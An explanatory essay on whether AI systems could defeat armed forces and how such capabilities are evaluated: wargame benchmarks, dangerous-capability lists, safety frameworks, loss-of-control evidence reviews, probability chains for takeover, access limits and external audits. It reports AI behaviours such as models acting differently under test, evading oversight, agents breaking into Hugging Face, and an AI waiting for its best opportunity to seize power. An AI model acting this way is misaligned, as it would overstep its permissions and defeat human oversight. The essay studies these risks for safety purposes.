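Having AI play the humans as well would be cheaper. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that this would work, because even a model that copied human decisions would not capture how weird people are. The board game Go offers some support for this. In 2023, an amateur beat one of the strongest Go programs in 14 games out of 15 with an odd strategy that researchers' software had found. The program had learned mainly from games against itself and had never faced anything like it. An AI general that had beaten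 only imitation humans might have similar gaps.

Testers could learn more from a handicap than from a win rate, by measuring how small a force an AI can command and still win half its games against experienced officers. If it needed only half as many units as the officers, its command would be equivalent to a fourfold gain in quality under Lanchester's square law. If it needed only a third, the gain would reach RAND's ninefold ceiling. The test would not show whether the AI could obtain the units.

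### Could a realistic test teach an AI to fight?

Any test that scores plans automatically can also be used to train an AI to plan. The Stratego system became so strong by playing repeatedly and learning from the results. A public wargame that modelled real forces accurately and ran without human umpires would let anyone train a military AI in the same way. A fixed set of scenarios is less useful for training, but a marking scheme for battle plans can still help teach an AI to write them.

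Researchers have mostly dealt with this by making their tests less specific. Li and colleagues removed names and weapon types from WARBENCH, limited it to small engagements, and warned against using it for real operations. The warning can't stop anyone who ignores it, so preventing misuse depends mostly on leaving out detail. Payne released the simulation's code, but the simulation uses invented countries and simplified forces. Jensen and colleagues published all their scenarios, which involve choosing between broad policies rather than planning an attack.

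If a test is kept vague, a model may do well in its simplified world because the hard parts are missing. Testers of other dangerous abilities have tried two alternatives. One is to test knowledge that is related to the dangerous task but harmless in itself, as the WMDP benchmark did in 2024 for biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The other is to test in secret. The US agency responsible for nuclear weapons has tested Anthropic's models in a classified setting to see whether they would reveal sensitive information. Outsiders cannot check a secret test, and they learn only what the agency and the company choose to tell them.

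Secrecy seems the more practical option for realistic wargames, because armed forces already have simulators and experienced opponents. But they also want better AI for themselves. The Marine Corps describes its tournament as a step towards bringing AI into wargaming, and its organisers could use the games to find the AI's weaknesses and then correct them.

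## Can anyone tell before deployment whether a system has this capacity?

Nobody can test directly whether an AI could defeat a country's armed forces, because a fully realistic test would be an attack. Testers instead list the abilities an AI would need, test them one at a time, and judge from the results how close a model is to having them all. They have good tests for some abilities and hardly any for others, and they disagree about how to combine the results.

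### What would an AI need to be able to do?

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) gives an influential early list of nine dangerous abilities, two of which bear directly on armed force. Weapons acquisition is the ability to gain access to existing weapons or help build new ones. Political strategy is the ability to do the planning needed to win influence where many actors compete, and a high score in forecasting competitions about world affairs would be one sign of it. The others are cyberattack, deception, persuasion, long-term planning, building new AI systems, spreading to new computers, and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances).

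Bengio and colleagues published a similar table in 2026 with seven abilities relevant to loss of control. It includes deception, persuasion, evading oversight and autonomous replication. It leaves out weapons and political strategy, which makes sense for a table about escaping control, but an AI could therefore have all seven abilities and still be unable to defeat even a small military unit. Bengio and colleagues add that experts don't agree on which combination of abilities would be enough for loss of control, or at what level.

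Some of what matters lies outside the model. Shevlane and colleagues warned that testing a model reveals less about risks that depend on the society around it. For example, no test of the model can show how much of its arsenal a military has connected to AI.

The table lists abilities that an AI might need for one or another route to hard power, with the closest published tests.

| Ability | Closest tests | What they leave out |
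|---|---|---|
| Earning money | Remote Labor Index | Finding clients, and keeping funds that someone else wants back |
| Copying itself | RepliBench | Completing every step in a row while someone tries to remove the copies |
| Producing weapons | Developers' tests on biological and chemical weapons | Drones, missiles, and the factories that make them |
| Running an industrial base | Real and simulated shops | Mines, power stations and nearly everything else |
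| Commanding forces | Wargames and WARBENCH | Supplying an army and replacing its losses over months |
| Persuading armed forces to stand down | Persuasion experiments with volunteers | Officials who can check a threat with advisers and allies |

The gaps in testing are widest for the abilities closest to fighting. Armed forces may have unpublished tests of their own, but developers can't use those to decide whether to release a model.

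### Where do companies and laws draw the line?

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. These frameworks typically set thresholds for a few dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic's thresholds include one for automating AI research and one for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) records changes to both. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It listed autonomous replication and long-range autonomy separately as subjects for further research, without full thresholds. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also considered whether a model could reason well enough to "undermine human control" (quoted in *The Loss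 of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2025).

None of these thresholds covers commanding forces, accumulating money or building an industrial base. The weapons thresholds are mainly meant to stop people from misusing a model. The threshold for AI research is probably the most relevant to takeover, because an AI that speeds up research could help produce successors with all the other abilities. This threshold is useful as an early warning, since one for defeating armies would come far too late. But it doesn't measure how much further a model would have to go to be able to defeat them.

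California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, but lets them choose their own thresholds. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incidents it covers include a model evading the control of its developer or user. An AI that quietly acquired computing power for a year without hurting anyone might therefore not meet the law's definition of catastrophe for most of that time.

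The EU Code of Practice lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks. Companies that sign it must assess and reduce that risk, define levels of risk, and decide which levels they will accept. The Code helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, but the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the systems that would matter most if an AI tried to take over an existing arsenal.

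Bengio and colleagues find it difficult to say at what point a model would be dangerous enough to justify mandatory safeguards. Even with agreed thresholds, abilities might combine in ways that nobody understands yet. A model just below the threshold on five tests could be more dangerous than one just above it on a single test.

### Nineteen studies under review

In October 2026, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed how good the existing tests are. They chose 19 studies of eight properties, such as deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 ratings in all. For each, three reviewers asked:

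- Does the test measure the property it claims to measure (construct validity)?
- Does it cover the whole property (content validity)?
- Would the result hold outside the laboratory (external validity)?

They answered "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A finding counted as speculative if it received even one "insufficient". Otherwise, it counted as strong evidence if a majority of the answers were "reasonable", and as weak evidence if a majority were "proceed with caution".

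Only one of the 25 ratings was strong, and it went to a study that found models lacked situational awareness. The reviewers judged six of the eight properties "weakly plausible", situational awareness "weakly implausible" and autonomous replication "speculative". External validity scored worst, with the reviewers urging caution in 24 cases and answering "insufficient" in the other.

Uuk and colleagues use "weakly plausible" to describe the quality and direction of the evidence, and they stress that it does not mean the danger is unlikely. They chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results, so even a sample tilted towards alarming findings produced only weak evidence. But the models in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier.

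The "speculative" verdict on autonomous replication shows a limit of the method. The verdict was given because two studies had opposite results, but those results do not really conflict, since the Fudan University experiment tested only the easy part of replication and RepliBench included the hard parts.

Better studies may not solve the problem of external validity. Uuk and colleagues think it may be impossible to test the most dangerous properties both realistically and responsibly. A researcher can watch an agent run a shop with real money, but can't let one try to take over a real air base. If so, weak evidence is the best anyone will have before deployment, and a government that waits for strong evidence may get it only after the harm has happened. Uuk and colleagues want regulators to fund better tests and incident reporting, without treating the risk as proven or dismissing it.

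### Tests that models outgrow

Even a valid test stops being informative once models pass nearly all of it. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that a model completes about half the time. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the test had few tasks long enough for the model to fail.

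The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, or about 3.6 doublings. If time horizons double every four months, as they recently have, that range spans more than a year of progress. A company that had set a threshold at 24 hours could not have known whether the model had crossed it.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on tasks where a computer could check the answer and did worse on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people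 did. But they are improving on such tasks too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

Benchmarks can greatly overstate how well AI does ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths that benchmark scores imply with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmarks implied tasks 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and reports that scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check. War is messier than office work, so scores on clean tasks probably exaggerate how well a model would run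 a military campaign.

METR's measure also counts a task as within reach if the model succeeds half the time. That rate is fine for software, where someone can run the program again, but too low for battles that decide a war. METR explains that measuring a 99% success rate would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

### Getting a model to do its best

Tests can also underestimate a model's capacity, which is more dangerous here than overestimating it. A model may fail because it had poor tools, too little money or too few attempts. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that thresholds mean little without rigorous testing. Testers should have versions of a model without its usual refusals and be able to improve it with extra tools or further training, as a determined user might. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a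 test, so reassuring results may not carry over to deployment.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks both overstate and understate what agents can do. Tasks precise enough to grade automatically can also be trained on, so a model may learn the test without gaining the wider ability. But an agent that could do a job may fail the benchmark because it can't pass a website's check for human users.

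One proposal is to also test agents on a few long, messy tasks in the real world. People may step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, and they read the records of what it did instead of relying on a single score. In the first trial, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but it made two mistakes. It forgot where it had stored some credentials, so a person had to help, and it made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The trial cost about $1,000, including $25 to write the app. Nearly all of the money went on checking whether Apple had finished its review.

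One success like this shows that something is possible but little about how reliable it is. An agent with only a 5% chance of success could still succeed on its first attempt. Kapoor and colleagues accept this and list other drawbacks: nobody can repeat the conditions exactly, agents are hard to compare, and human help makes it hard to tell who did the work.

Cost limits such trials. An Anthropic researcher spent about $20,000 on having agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, and repeating that a hundred times would cost $2 million. A company that spends far more on training a model can easily afford this, but most university researchers can't, so thorough elicitation often won't happen unless developers pay for it.

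Open-world trials are suited to testing the early steps an AI might take to gain power. Researchers can let an agent earn money, hire people or run an organisation under supervision. They cannot let it fight, so the most realistic method available cannot test whether it could defeat armed forces.

### Adding up the parts

Uuk and colleagues decline to combine their eight verdicts into one estimate. The properties may all be necessary for loss of control, but nobody has shown that they would be sufficient together, or how they interact.

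In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score a model on motive, ability to do harm and ability to escape monitoring, then multiply the three scores. These categories resemble the means, motive and opportunity that METR looked at. Across 13 models, the product had a correlation of 0.84 with how often the models failed in contained simulations.

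This is a promising result, but 13 models are a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. Huang and colleagues also built the simulated scenarios from the same three factors as the score, which makes a correlation more likely. The score ranks models by how often they misbehave in a simulation and was never meant to measure whether one could defeat an army.

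Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is the best-known attempt to put a probability on the whole chain. It divides the argument into six steps, each conditional on the ones before it.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that has advanced abilities, makes plans and understands its strategic position | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
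| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humans permanently lose power | 40% |
| The outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. "Advanced abilities" sets a high bar. In the summary in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), it means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, engineering, persuasion, and military or political strategy.

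Carlsmith treated the 5% as a rough estimate. Low and high guesses for the steps gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and the central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood. Carlsmith later raised the central estimate to more than 10%.

Armed forces matter mostly at the fifth step of Carlsmith's argument, where they might stop an AI that had already done great damage. Someone who accepted his other estimates but gave the AI only a 1% chance of succeeding at that step would get a total probability of about 0.13%, while a 90% chance would bring the total to nearly 12%. Disagreement about military power can therefore change the total by a factor of 90, and the fifth step also has the fewest tests.

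### Do unlikely steps compound?

Steckler's argument that too many unlikely events would have to coincide rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose an AI has one route to victory, with five steps, and a 50% chance at each. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing them all is

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

But the steps may have a common cause. Suppose nobody knows whether the AI is strong or weak, and both are equally likely. A strong AI has a 90% chance at every step and a weak one has a 10% chance. The average for each step is still 50%, but the chance of completing all five is now

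(0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.30

This is nearly ten times as high. The mistake is to estimate each step independently of the others. Multiplying the probabilities still works if each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. An AI that has completed the first step is probably a strong one, so its chance of completing the second is 82%. Its chances at the next three are about 89%, 90% and 90%, and the product of all five is again about 30%.

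An AI might also have more than one route. The table shows its chance of completing at least one route of this kind.

| | One route | Ten routes |
|---|---|---|
| Every step is independent | 3% | 27% |
| Each step depends on whether the AI is strong or weak | 30% | 50% |

Extra routes raise the AI's chance of success most when they are independent. In the second row, a strong AI would probably succeed within a few attempts and a weak one would fail at all ten, so the overall chance of success can't rise much above the 50% chance that the AI is strong.

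Having ten routes also helps the AI less than it seems to, because the AI may not get ten attempts. A failed attempt would alert governments, which could shut the system down, study what it had done and make the remaining routes harder. An AI that expected this might wait for its best opportunity and try only once. Its chance of success would then be that of its best route, which could be well above the average for all ten.

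Splitting an event into steps can mislead even when forecasters account for correlation. People rarely say that anything is 99% likely, so each extra step tends to lower the final estimate. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave each about a 50% chance and arrived at 2%, but Trump won the nomination. One case proves little, since events with a 2% chance do happen. Still, the stages were clearly connected, because a candidate who survives the first few is stronger than he looked at the start.

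Pessimists can use the same trick. If preventing a takeover requires six things to go right, each with a 90% chance, the chance that all six do is only 53%. A writer can make disaster look remote or likely by choosing whether to list the steps needed for a takeover or the steps needed to prevent one.

Steckler's objection seems strongest for obstacles that have little to do with how clever the AI is. An artillery piece with no network connection stays offline however capable the AI is, and writing better software does not end a battery shortage. The objection is weaker for steps such as deceiving people, planning and hiding, since an AI that is very good at one of these may well be good at the others.

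Developers who argue that a model is safe can make the same error. Anthropic's report has three layers of argument: its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that Anthropic has not found, and its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm anyway. Suppose three such layers each had a 10% chance of failing. If they were independent, all three would fail 0.1% of the time. But if there were also a 2% chance of a single mistake that undermined all three, such as badly underestimating the model, the chance of all three failing would rise to about 2.1%. Nearly all of that risk would come from the shared mistake, so adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would barely help.

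### Limiting what an AI can reach

Apollo Research proposes a way to act without settling any of these estimates. Stix and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet understand abilities and tendencies well enough to rely on them, and that people should control what surrounds the AI. They look at three things:

- The deployment context is the job and the place where the AI does it. Military systems, critical infrastructure and AI research count as high-stakes, and operators should work out how one failure there could set off others.
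- Affordances should each be necessary for the job, and operators should consider everything else that they would make possible.
- Permissions are what the AI may do with its affordances. It should have the fewest that the job allows.

An AI that plans fuel deliveries for an army needs to see how much fuel each depot has. It doesn't need to send orders to drivers, much less connect to the system that assigns targets. An inspector could check in an afternoon whether the AI has more access than it needs by looking at its accounts and connections, without knowing how intelligent it is.

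People can check whether a system's access stays within a limit, but a capability threshold depends on a measurement that may be wrong by a factor of ten. Stix and colleagues point out that limiting access would also reduce the damage from ordinary malfunctions, which even a perfectly aligned system could have.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the proposal. First, access is useful, so they expect economic and strategic pressure to put AI into more important jobs with wider permissions, until society reaches what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which a single trigger could cause a loss of control. Second, a very capable AI might get more access than anyone meant to give it, for instance by manipulating a user into granting it. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, although OpenAI meant them to work in isolation.

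Limits work best on systems that can't get around them, and someone has to test a system to know whether it can. But this test is much narrower than estimating whether the AI could conquer a country, since it only has to show whether the AI can escape one particular set of restrictions.

IST also suggests watching for signs of loss of control, as intelligence agencies watch for signs of an attack. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists seven warning signs, including acquiring resources without authorisation. Its scale starts at Level 0, where there are no signs anywhere. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research, and Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. At Level 5, the highest, control has failed and corrections no longer work.

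Assigning a level takes much judgement. Level 4 includes evidence of strategic concealment and cases that combine three or more signs, so an isolated incident in which an agent hid what it had done could arguably count as either Level 2 or Level 4. Warning signs also come from systems already running. They can inform the decision about the next model, but would give little notice of an AI that behaved well until it was confident of winning.

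### Who checks what developers report?

Developers run most of these tests themselves and decide what to publish, so outsiders mainly check the developers' reasoning. METR has done this several times for Anthropic.

METR (2026) severely criticised a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, based partly on a survey of staff who used them. METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR considered the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion, because METR's own tests and other later evidence supported it.

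*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and that its best task-based tests for automated research no longer distinguished between models. The report itself includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. That review might catch errors, but if Claude were misaligned in a way that Anthropic had missed, its approval would be very weak evidence that the assessment was right.

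METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers one of them. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers have no way of knowing about reviews that a company does veto.

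For the part on automated research, METR had much wider access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two groups of experts who had looked at much the same evidence might therefore disagree about whether the models had crossed a threshold set in advance. The evidence was ambiguous even to those who saw all of it. METR says that much of what Anthropic redacted from its wider assessment of AI research had several plausible interpretations.

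A threshold protects people only if crossing it triggers a response. If the company that set the threshold also decides whether a model has crossed it, the company has a commercial reason to wait for clearer evidence. An outside reviewer such as METR can object, but METR had no power to delay a release.

Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31. The commitment is voluntary, and the companies will choose and presumably pay their own auditors, as companies do with financial auditors. Financial auditors follow detailed accounting rules, but minimum standards for the AI companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the first AI auditors may start work without a common standard.
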